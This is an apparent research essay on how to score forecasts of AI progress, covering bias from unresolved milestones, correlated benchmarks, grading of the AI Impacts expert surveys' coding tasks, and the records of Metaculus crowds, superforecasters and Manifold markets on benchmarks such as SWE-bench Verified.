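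Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how long an infection takes to cause symptoms. Early in an outbreak, people infected recently appear in the data only if they fell ill quickly. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (Overton, Stage and colleagues, 2020) estimated an average of 3.49 days for COVID-19 without correcting for this and 4.69 days with the correction. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) points out that a quarantine meant to catch 99% of cases would last 10 days based on the uncorrected estimate and 14 days based on the corrected one.

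Looking only at failed predictions produces the opposite mistake. By 2026, a five-year prediction made in 2016 can have failed, but a 20-year prediction made that same year cannot. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that failed predictions are therefore disproportionately short ones. A collection of famous failures will make forecasters look too fast, however good their other predictions were.

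### Scoring milestones that have not arrived

The remedy is to score every milestone on the original list and give credit for the waiting time so far. If F(t) is the forecast probability of arrival by time t, and f(t) is the density, meaning the probability per year at that moment, then the log score at checking date c is

ln f(t) for a milestone reached at time t, and
ln(1 − F(c)) for a milestone not yet reached.

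The second line uses the forecaster's probability that the milestone would not arrive by the checking date. In the example above, the forecaster gave a density of 10% per year and a 70% chance that the milestone would not arrive within three years. The table compares this forecaster with two others, one who spread the probability evenly over 5 years and one who spread it evenly over 20. Three milestones have arrived and seven have not.

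| Range of forecast | Score on the three reached | Score on the seven unreached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −4.8 | −6.4 | −11.2 |
| 10 years (correct) | −6.9 | −2.5 | −9.4 |
| 20 years | −9.0 | −1.1 | −10.1 |

Higher scores are better. The forecaster who predicted the fastest progress wins if the scorer counts only the milestones that were reached, but the correct forecaster wins when all ten count. This comparison is also a rescaling test with factors of one-half and two. Of all possible ranges, exactly 10 years gives the best total score.

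*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other scores by cutting off the forecast at the same point as the data and then applying the ordinary score to what remains. For the CRPS with a fixed checking date, this means adding up the Brier scores only up to that date. Improvised corrections can reward worse forecasts. In the paper's experiments, scores whose weights depended on the forecast being evaluated sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true distribution.

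For the AI Impacts surveys, a Brier score at the checking date is probably safer than the density, because three points don't determine a curve's slope very well. It also avoids the trap if the scorer includes every milestone on the list.

Outcome percentiles need a different adjustment. An unreached milestone in the example must have a percentile between 30 and 100. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) spreads each unreached milestone evenly over that part of the histogram. The seven unreached milestones then add one to each of the seven upper tenths, and the three reached milestones should add about one to each of the three lower tenths, so the histogram is flat, as it should be. But the upper part is flat by construction, so it provides no evidence that the later years of the forecast are right.

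No correction can supply that evidence. Two forecasts that agree up to the checking date get the same score even if one puts the remaining milestones in 2030 and the other in 2100. The correction also assumes that the timing of the check is unrelated to the outcomes, which is false if someone decides to grade old forecasts because a famous milestone was just reached.

Sometimes the scorer has a record only of the milestones that arrived, not of those still open. The scorer can then use Overton and colleagues' method, which divides each outcome percentile by the forecast probability of arriving before the cut-off. In the example, a milestone that arrived after 1.5 years has an outcome percentile of 15, but its percentile among arrivals within the first three years is 50 (15% ÷ 30%). With this method, the scorer cannot tell whether too few milestones arrived overall.

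### "Yes" can come early, but "no" has to wait

Yes/no questions with deadlines create a similar imbalance. Suppose 100 questions ask whether different milestones will arrive within a year, each has a 40% chance, and arrivals are spread evenly over the year. After six months, about 20 questions have resolved, all of them "yes". Scored on those 20 alone, a forecaster who correctly said 40% every time looks far too slow. The apparent bias disappears by the deadline, when about 40 questions have resolved "yes" and 60 "no".

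Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, illustrate this with a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be "yes", because a "no" can't be confirmed until 2040. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset used to test AI forecasters, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the time of scoring. For milestone questions, that means waiting until the deadline has passed before scoring any of them, including those that have already resolved "yes".

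Dillon analysed the resolved yes/no questions without this restriction, because Dillon thought the selection problem affected only date questions. But a yes/no question that resolved "yes" before its deadline would have entered the sample, while similar questions that remained open would not. The effect was probably small, since half of the resolved yes/no questions ran for 77 days or less.

The problem can remain after a question's deadline passes, because someone still has to enter the result. Someone who wrote many of Metaculus's AI questions told Dillon of plans to resolve up to 40 overdue ones, but had not done so 18 months later. If moderators resolve dramatic successes promptly and forget about milestones that weren't reached, forecasters will continue to look too slow.

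### Thirty milestones are not thirty tests

The usual significance tests treat each milestone as separate evidence, but AI milestones often move together. During AI Digest's survey, OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified and also raised the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability.

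Suppose forecasters gave each of 30 milestones a 30% chance and 15 arrived instead of the expected nine. If the milestones were independent, a result at least that high would happen by luck only about once in 60 times, which looks like good evidence that the forecasters were too slow. If n milestones each have probability p and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the number that arrive is

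n × p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the milestones are uncorrelated, the standard deviation is 2.5 milestones, and a count of 15 is well outside the normal range. A correlation of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, raises the standard deviation to 7.8, which puts 15 within the normal range. The 30 milestones then provide about as much information on whether forecasters were too slow or too fast overall as three independent ones would.

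If 421 people all underestimate the effect of one new kind of model, they have made one shared mistake. Their agreement makes the median more precise, but not better evidence of a lasting bias. Overlapping forecasts also share errors, since a surprise in 2025 affects forecasts for the end of both 2025 and 2026. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* treats ordinary uniformity tests as straightforward only when each forecast is made one step ahead. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) adds separate tests for dependence, because percentiles can be uniform and still depend on one another over time. Bosse and colleagues advise against formal uniformity tests in most applied work.

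Scorers can group related predictions so that one topic doesn't dominate the result. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions that the AI Futures Project graded were about computing power, so it averaged within each category before combining the categories. Scorers can also leave out every milestone affected by one model, such as o3, and check whether the error stays in the same direction.

Correlation between questions also makes the winners of a forecasting contest a poor guide to whether forecasters were too slow or too fast. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who picks one outcome of a presidential election and bases every other answer on it. This strategy fails completely half the time, but it has a much better chance of first place than reporting one's uncertainty honestly. After a year of rapid AI progress, the top of a leaderboard may likewise include people whose forecasts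 all assumed rapid progress, and their success is weak evidence about whether the next year's forecasts should be higher.

### Which questions, and whose answers?

Whether forecasters appear too slow or too fast can depend on which questions they were asked. Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and research papers, so they would have appeared too slow if all the questions had been about benchmarks. Writing questions after the events is even riskier because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, news reports are far more likely to cover events that happened than events that unsurprisingly didn't. A list of milestones compiled from AI news will therefore contain too many successes.

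Who answers a survey also affects whether its forecasts turn out too slow or too fast. AI Impacts suspects that optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and expects this to make median forecasts of human-level AI earlier, though by less than a few decades. According to Epoch AI, people in AI Digest's survey who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 also tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. With fewer of them, the survey would probably have had lower medians, and so a smaller overshoot on SWE-bench Verified and a larger undershoot on Cybench. If a group this bullish was too slow, most other groups were probably slower still, but if it was too fast, the error may be limited to the people who volunteered.

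Even within one survey, the medians for different questions may come from different people. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, note that every question was optional and that the survey stayed open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Each median therefore mixes forecasts from before and after the o3 announcement, and AI Digest found that the later ones were generally higher. A scorer with the individual answers can separate the two groups and compare only people who answered the same questions.

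## Did AI researchers date coding milestones correctly?

Many forecasts from AI Impacts' 2016 survey have now come due. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that 352 of the 1,634 machine-learning researchers they contacted responded, between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Each respondent saw only four of the 32 narrow tasks, so as few as 24 people answered about a given task. Those answers were split between fixed-probability and fixed-year versions of the question, so a median may be based on only about a dozen answers.

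### Levermore's score

Levermore (2023) graded the fixed-probability answers 5.5 years after the survey, using public results up to February 2023. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 because many of the rulings were debatable. The researchers' median answers implied about nine. Levermore estimated that number by eye, but linear interpolation between the published dates gives 9.2.

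The researchers were therefore about right on how many tasks would arrive, but much less successful at predicting which ones. Their Brier score was 0.21, and someone who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215. That is a skill score of about 0.01, which means almost no improvement over the constant forecast. Nobody in 2016 knew that 31% of the tasks would arrive, but any single probability between 20% and 40%, applied to all 32 tasks, would have scored 0.23 or better.

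The researchers did have some idea of the order in which the tasks would arrive. Of the eight tasks whose even-odds date had passed, four had arrived, compared with six of the other 24. If the forecasts are randomly reassigned among the tasks, the average score over all possible reassignments is 0.27, and about one in nine reassignments scores at least as well as the researchers did. Levermore tested the order with a single random reassignment, which scored 0.31, much worse than the researchers and worse than the average reassignment.

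Round numbers are probably part of the problem. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median answer for when AI would have an even chance of success was exactly ten years. Those tasks included writing Python code, assembling any Lego set and composing a hit song. If researchers say "ten years" about anything that seems hard but possible, their answers can't show which of those tasks AI will do first.

### Why there are two scores

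Levermore initially reported a Brier score of 0.19. Two days later, after a reader who was grading the same survey disputed several rulings, Levermore changed two of them. The ruling on whether AI could beat the best human players of the video game Starcraft 2 changed from yes to no, because an AI system had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions. The ruling on whether a machine could explain its moves in any computer game that machines play well changed from no to yes, partly because ChatGPT had explained its moves well in a game of Scrabble.

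The total stayed at 10. The Starcraft change did not affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task was achieved. The whole increase came from the other task. Levermore had treated its forecast as 10%, so its Brier score rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks.

Another 18 tasks have a 10% forecast and a "no" ruling, and changing any one of them to "yes" would add the same amount. For example, Levermore ruled that AI could not yet write a high school history essay that would earn high marks, and calculated that the opposite ruling would raise the score to 0.24. If the true count was at one end of Levermore's interval of 7 to 15, the score could be as low as 0.14 or as high as 0.34. The uncertainty that the rulings add to the score is far larger than the difference between the researchers' score and that of someone who gave every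 task the same probability.

The table gives the scores from Levermore's rescaling test, which used the rounding rule. The last column keeps the corrected rulings but instead uses straight lines that start at 0% at the time of the survey and stop at 90%.

| Predicted waits | First version | Corrected version | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.231 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.218 |
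| As given | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.216 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.222 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.246 |

The original waits score best in every column, so the survey gives no sign that researchers were generally too slow or too fast. But the evidence is weaker than Levermore's figures suggest, because with straight lines, a change of 1.2 in either direction hardly affects the score. Rounding exaggerates the effect, since a small change can turn a 50% forecast into a 10% one, or the reverse.

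### The two coding tasks

Only two of the 32 tasks were about programming. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander estimated the year AI first did each task and compared it with the researchers' median date. His grades match Levermore's on every task except the history essay, but the two sets of grades are not independent, because Alexander commented on a draft of Levermore's.

| Task | 10% date | Even-odds date | 90% date | First done | Error |
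|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2019 | 2026 | 2036 | 2021 | 5 years too slow |
| Learn to sort long lists | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 | 1 year too fast |

The error in the Python forecast is large but not shocking, because by linear interpolation the researchers gave AI roughly a one-in-five chance of achieving the task by mid-2021.

It is also unclear whether AI did the task in 2021. Under the question's rules, the system would be "given only" a specification and some examples. Codex, a language model that writes code, had learned from public programs, which include many copies of quicksort, and Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought this broke the condition. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when someone sets it the task, not to its training. In the Starcraft question, for example, the system would be given a video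 of the screen, and nobody took this to mean that it could train on nothing else.

Levermore's reading fits the wording better, but it turns the task into reproducing one of the best-known algorithms in computing. The researchers may have been imagining a harder task, in which the system works out the method from examples. If so, their forecast was too late by less than five years. Ruling that AI had not done the task would also improve the researchers' overall Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19, because Levermore treated the Python forecast as 10%.

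The sorting task is even harder to judge. It asked for a system that learns to sort lists much longer than any it trained on, without being given the form of the solution. At the time, a kind of neural network called a Neural GPU could do something similar for addition. As evidence that AI had done the task, Levermore cited a sorting method whose developers had tested it on up to a billion numbers and found it more than three times as fast as a standard C++ routine. Those speed tests don't show that a system discovered how to sort, which was the question. Stein-Perlman insisted that language models don't count for this task, but accepted Levermore's ruling because the method wasn't a language model. Levermore noted that nobody had tried to find flaws in the reasoning.

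These two tasks can't show whether researchers generally predicted coding milestones too late, because there was one error in each direction and both rulings are open to dispute. For context, the table groups the other tasks and compares the number expected after 5.5 years, estimated using straight lines, with the number Levermore judged had been achieved.

| Group | Tasks | Expected | Arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
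| Coding and answering factual questions | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Playing games and controlling robots | 10 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 17 | 3.4 | 4 |

The researchers' overall total was good because two errors cancelled out. They predicted coding and question-answering milestones too late, and game and robotics milestones too early. The only game task achieved was winning at poker. Levermore also noticed faster progress than expected in text generation and coding, and slower progress in games and robotics. Grouping tasks after seeing the results exaggerates such contrasts, and the five tasks in the first row are closely related, since language models drove most of the progress on them. Even so, a gap this wide is unlikely to be only luck.

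### How "feasible" tilts a ruling

Part of the gap may come from the definition of "feasible". A task counted as feasible if a lab that chose to do it could succeed within a year, so a task could be feasible without any public success. Levermore counted only public successes and acknowledges that this probably undercounts feasible tasks.

The undercount affects some tasks more than others. Labs sell chatbots and coding tools, so they have reason to attempt related tasks and announce their successes. They have little reason to beat people at the video game Angry Birds. Researchers gave that task a 90% chance of being feasible within six years, one of the highest chances they gave any task. It hadn't happened by 2023, and Levermore thought this was mainly because no lab had seriously tried.

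Levermore also considered four unmet tasks: Angry Birds, folding laundry, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and mastering Go with no more practice games than a human professional has. Levermore roughly guessed that if the top labs had started work on them a year earlier, they would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two by early 2023. Counting a task as met only after a public success therefore makes researchers' forecasts look too early for tasks that labs ignore, but dates the tasks that labs compete on fairly accurately.

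If a judge doesn't require a demonstration, almost any task can seem feasible with a year's work and a large lab's budget. One reader argued that the Starcraft task was already feasible because the system could probably have beaten anyone if its developers hadn't deliberately limited how fast it could act. That may be right, but no match had been played without the limit.

The one-year allowance also moves the arrival dates a year earlier. If a system that appears in 2021 shows that the task was feasible in 2020, the researchers' forecast for Python was six years too late rather than five. For the sorting task, the arrival date moves from 2022 to 2021, which matches the median forecast.

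### The ten-year check

Levermore couldn't score the fixed-year answers in 2023, but the ten-year mark passed in May and June 2026. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median ten-year answer was 50% for both coding tasks.

These rulings are the author's own. The Python task was feasible by mid-2026 and, on Levermore's reading, had been for about five years. On Stein-Perlman's reading, a lab would have to remove sorting programs from the training data and then test whether the model could work out the method from examples. A leading lab could probably have done this too. AI systems were repairing most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, although they had seen plenty of code in training. The sorting task was probably feasible as well, but this is less certain because the best evidence is the sorting method that Levermore cited.

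For the fixed-year answers, none of this affects the score:

(0.5 − 1)² = (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25.

The rulings matter more for the respondents who gave dates. Their medians also imply a 50% chance of reaching the Python milestone by 2026, but a 90% chance for the sorting milestone.

| Task | Respondents were given | Chance by mid-2026 | Brier score if feasible | Brier score if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
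| Python | Years | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Python | Probabilities | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sorting | Years | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sorting | Probabilities | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If both tasks were feasible, the average score is 0.25 for respondents given years and 0.13 for those given probabilities. If sorting was not feasible, the second average rises to 0.53. Grace and colleagues gave the two versions equal weight in their 2017 paper. Likewise, averaging the medians from the two versions gives a 70% chance for sorting. If both tasks were feasible, that forecast scores 0.09, and the average for the two tasks is 0.17.

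The fixed-year answers implied that one of the two tasks would arrive, and both did. This is very weak evidence that researchers underestimated the pace of progress. If each task had a 50% chance and the two were independent, both would arrive a quarter of the time. Progress in AI probably affects them together, which would make that outcome more likely.

The sorting task also shows how much the form of the question matters. Researchers were randomly assigned to give either dates or probabilities for the same task. Those who gave dates put even odds on AI managing it by 2021, while those who gave probabilities didn't reach even odds until 2026. If AI reached this milestone in 2022, the first group was about a year too early and the second about four years too late.

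Other tasks showed the same effect as sorting. The median reached even odds within ten years for 28 of the 32 tasks when respondents gave dates, but for only 16 when they gave probabilities for fixed years. Grace and colleagues combined the two sets of answers and reported 20. Levermore compared ten tasks and doubted that the effect was consistent, because the fixed-year version produced later forecasts for only five. Across all 32 tasks, the fixed-year answers imply a clearly lower chance by 2026 for 21, a higher chance for four, and an equal chance or one too close to compare for seven. The effect is therefore common, but there are exceptions, including Python.

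This makes it risky to call the researchers too slow or too fast based on one version of the question. Levermore's finding of little overall bias covers only the version that produced earlier dates. If the fixed-year respondents held the same beliefs as the others and only expressed them differently, neither set of answers reliably records what researchers expected.

### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

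AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022. According to Alexander's dates, AI could already write simple Python code, but the median respondent gave even odds of that happening by 2025, only a year earlier than respondents had said in 2016. For sorting, the date moved from 2021 to 2027, so it was about five years away in both surveys.

Alexander argues that many respondents gave whatever delay sounded reasonable for a hard problem. If someone always says "about six years" and the task arrives in 2023, their 2016 answer is off by one year and their 2022 answer by five. Across all 32 tasks, the median date moved three years later between the two surveys, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same delay.

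Respondents may also have read the tasks strictly. Anyone who agreed with Stein-Perlman that a model trained on quicksort doesn't count could reasonably have predicted a future date for the Python task. Respondents may also have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do. Alexander tested this assumption using five tasks that, according to the judges, ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. AI hadn't yet achieved those tasks when people answered, but the median forecasts still ranged from four to ten years. This assumption therefore can't explain the whole error, and Alexander suspects that the 2016 respondents were partly lucky.

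The 2023 survey took place in October, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues trimmed the most extreme answers and averaged the rest among respondents who gave dates. The expected wait until AI had an even chance of doing the Python task was about 2.5 years shorter than in 2022, and the wait for the sorting task was about 0.9 years shorter. Neither change was statistically significant. Respondents now expected the Python task soonest of all 39, about two years after Alexander thought AI had done it.

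The survey also included five new software tasks that a system had to complete without further human help. Respondents gave two of them at least even odds by 2028: building a website that takes payments and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further). Grace and colleagues report even-odds dates 12 years away for replicating a machine-learning paper and 19 years away for researching and writing one. The fifth task, finding and patching a security flaw in widely used open-source software, had even odds within ten years. The rulings in the table are again the author's own.

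| Task | Even odds | Feasible by December 2026? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model | By 2028 | Yes | High |
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Yes | Fairly high |
| Find and patch a security flaw | By 2033 | Yes | Fairly high |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | About 2035 | No ruling | – |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | About 2042 | No ruling | – |

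Fine-tuning is the easiest to settle because the system only has to download an open-source model and improve its score, by any amount, on one benchmark chosen in advance. An engineer can do this in a day or less, and by late November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as The Information reported.

The payment task is easier than its short name suggests. Grace and colleagues call it "constructing a payment processing site", which could mean building a rival to a payment company. In the full question, the task is to build a website that can take payments, including the customer-facing pages, the server and a secure payment connection. A competent developer using an existing payment service could do this in a few days, so a system that can do a week's work should be able to do it too.

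Two details make the ruling less certain. A website can pass its tests and still have security holes, so someone would have to inspect it before calling it secure. Payment companies also usually check the identity of a business that opens an account, and a person may have to complete that check. If that counts as "more input from humans", no system could pass, however well it writes code. A reasonable judge would treat the account as part of the specifications that the system receives at the start.

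The evidence on security flaws is also indirect. By the end of 2025, AI systems were doing well at finding weaknesses on Cybench and at repairing code on SWE-bench Verified. The survey question requires both skills, applied to software with more than 100,000 users. One flaw in any such project is enough, so a system could pass by finding an easy case.

All three rulings depend on how often a system has to succeed, which the definition of "feasible" doesn't specify. If one success in ten attempts is enough, these tasks became feasible earlier than if a customer must be able to rely on the result. A 50% success rate shows that a lab could do the task, but not that a business could depend on it.

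If the rulings are right, the payment and fine-tuning tasks arrived before the dates by which researchers gave them even odds. That alone doesn't show that the forecasts were too late, because neither date has passed and so neither task could have arrived late yet. If a task has even odds of arriving within five years and the same chance of arriving each year, it has roughly a 35% chance of arriving within the three years and two months since the survey. Even if the forecasts were right, both tasks would have arrived by now about one time in eight if they were independent, and more often if progress on one helps with the other.

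## Did crowds, superforecasters and markets do better?

On yes/no questions about AI, the crowd on Metaculus has a Brier score of 0.207. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey scored 0.21 when Levermore checked their forecasts. The two groups answered different questions, so the similar scores don't show that they are equally good, but they also don't support the idea that a forecasting crowd beats a survey of experts.

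### The record on Metaculus

In 2023, Metaculus calculated its own score on all 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI. It also scored 88 questions with numerical answers, after rescaling each question's range to 0–1. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Forecast | Yes/no questions (Brier) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
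| Baseline (50%, or a flat distribution) | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The weighted forecast gives more weight to people with good records and then makes the combined forecast more extreme. That helped on the yes/no questions and hurt slightly on the numerical ones, probably because the crowd was already overconfident on some of those. The crowd median's skill score is 0.17 on yes/no questions and 0.44 on numerical ones.

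Metaculus published these figures in reply to a critic who had used a smaller set of questions to call its yes/no forecasts "near chance". It simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd, which scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But someone who knows only how often AI questions resolve "yes", and always forecasts that percentage, is also perfectly calibrated. That person would have beaten the crowd median if fewer than 29% or more than 71% of the 64 questions resolved "yes".

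The questions also covered company funding, legislation and hardware, so the record is of little use for judging coding forecasts in particular. The tournament that Prieto analysed is more useful because it separates benchmarks from everything else. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament's 111 questions in 2019, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The forecasters expected slower progress than occurred on benchmarks but faster progress than occurred on computing power and research papers, so they showed no bias overall. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies, though that could be chance.

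The categories that the crowd overestimated are the least related to what AI systems can do. One measure of computing power was a list of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers may depend on conference deadlines. The relevant finding for coding forecasts is therefore that the crowd underestimated the speed of progress on benchmarks. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so this finding applies to forecasters who had not yet seen those models.

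Accuracy was poor, with a mean log score of 0.701 compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. A flat distribution scores 0, and about three in ten forecasts did worse than that. Prieto suggests that the questions were harder or that forecasters put in less effort, despite the prize money. The ranges that question writers chose could also explain part of the gap.

When forecasters expected too much progress, the result fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th, although calibrated forecasts would put four times as many results in the second range. Scores were no better on questions that resolved sooner or had more forecasters. However, each of these questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters, while many of the coding questions below had fewer than ten.

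### Superforecasters against experts

In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters underestimated progress, both in that contest and in a follow-up for 2023, and that AI experts underestimated it even more.

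A larger tournament produced the opposite order. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. QuALITY tests how well a system understands long passages of text.

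| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems scored well above what either experts or superforecasters expected on all three benchmarks. Over the four questions, the average log score was −1.55 for experts and −2.60 for superforecasters. Someone who had given each outcome a 50% chance would have done better, scoring −0.69.

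Including the Olympiad question makes the problem look worse than it is. The question asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could have resolved by 2025 only if AI won early. Without it, the average probabilities are 30% for experts and 12% for superforecasters, which is still a wide gap. But the same advance in language models raised all three benchmark scores, so those results are closer to one surprise than to three separate ones.

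Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Questions about climate technology suggest how superforecasters may have made up the ground they lost on AI:

| Question for 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
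| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their advantage on AI may therefore come less from technical knowledge than from a general tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field, since AI happened to progress rapidly after 2022.

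Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where even forecasts of rising scores were too low. The median forecast of the whole group was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

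None of these four questions involved coding or agent tasks. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY grade a single answer to each question, while an agent has to complete many steps, any of which can go wrong. The same language models that answer exam questions also write code, so a reasonable guess is that forecasters in 2022 would probably have underestimated progress on coding too. The results don't show by how much, and the guess doesn't extend to 2025, because by then forecasters had two more years of surprises to learn from.

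### Predicting the score itself

Several Metaculus questions asked directly for the best score on a coding or agent benchmark. Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024) concerned the original SWE-bench, without hints about which files to edit. *What will be the best score on the GAIA benchmark before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024) concerned a test in which AI systems answer questions by browsing the web and using other tools. For 2025, Metaculus copied questions from the AI Digest survey, including *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* and *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*

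The table scores the 2025 questions against the outcomes Epoch AI reported. A positive error means that forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. The last column is the rough CRPS, calculated here from the median and quartiles.

| Question | Forecast made | Forecasters | Median | Middle half | Outcome | Error | Rough CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | At close | 25 | 30.9 | 29.4–34.8 | 29.4 | −1.5 | 1.4 |
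| GAIA, 2024 | At close | 19 | 65 | – | 65.1 | +0.1 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | December 2024 | 5 | 79.8 | 74.5–85.4 | 80.9 | +1.1 | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 (student group) | February 2025 | 10 | 94.2 | 90.5–96.9 | 80.9 | −13.3 | 11.9 |
| Cybench, 2025 | December 2024 | 8 | 70.3 | 59.3–80.0 | 82 | +11.7 | 8.7 |

The two forecasts from 2024 look very accurate, but forecasters could update them until 31 December, when anyone could look up the best score so far. The same was true in 2025, when the last Metaculus estimates were 81.8 for SWE-bench Verified and 82.6 for Cybench, each within a point of the outcome.

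The December 2024 Metaculus forecasts are a real test of foresight. Both medians were closer to the outcome than the AI Digest survey's, which is encouraging, but only five people had answered one question and eight the other.

A crowd's accuracy depends heavily on who is in it. In February 2025, ten people forecasting through Harvard's AI Safety Student Team answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), and their median was 13.3 points too high. Predicting no improvement on o3's 71.7% would have been more accurate.

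The date questions had a similar problem. In early 2025, 13 forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) gave a median of 21 September 2025. The best score was still nine points short at the end of that year, so the median was at least three months too early. Nine forecasters did better on Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), with a median of 29 July 2025. AI systems passed 75% before the year ended. Forecasters seem to have judged the pace of mid-range progress fairly well but expected scores to rise just as quickly near the top.

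A trader on Manifold had argued that whether scores could pass 90% depended on how many of the benchmark's problems were faulty, perhaps 3% or perhaps 7%. OpenAI later gave faulty tests as one of its reasons for abandoning the benchmark.

### Markets with several brackets

Manifold split the same questions into brackets, each with its own price. Brackets can differ in width, which makes the prices easy to misread. In February 2025, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* gave a 24% chance to a score between 75% and 85% and a 29% chance to one between 85% and 90%. The second bracket is half as wide, so traders thought each percentage point in it was, on average, more than twice as likely.

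Brackets can also leave gaps. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* had brackets for "70 - 84%" and "85% - 95%", so a score of 84.5% would fit no bracket.

The table gives scores for these markets and three others: *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, the RE-Bench market *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, and Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* The author scored the benchmark markets against Epoch AI's outcomes, and the time-horizon market against METR's estimates up to early March 2026. Figures in parentheses are the scores for giving every bracket the same probability. Log scores are better when higher, and ranked probability scores are better when lower.

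| Market | Prices from | Traders | Price of winning bracket | Log score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Near opening | 2 | 19% | −1.65 (−1.79) | 0.44 (0.53) |
| RE-Bench | February 2025 | 6 | 20% | −1.61 (−1.79) | 0.52 (0.53) |
| Cybench | February 2025 | 7 | 20% | −1.61 (−1.79) | 0.42 (0.53) |
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2025 | 15 | 24% | −1.44 (−1.79) | 0.46 (0.53) |
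| SWE-bench Verified, second market | Mid-2025 | 17 | 37% | −0.99 (−1.39) | 0.38 (0.38) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Autumn 2025 | 51 | 59% | −0.53 (−1.79) | 0.14 (0.53) |
| Time horizon | January 2026 | 67 | 13% | −2.04 (−1.79) | 0.76 (0.86) |
| Time horizon | After METR's result | 91 | 92% | −0.08 (−1.79) | 0.01 (0.86) |

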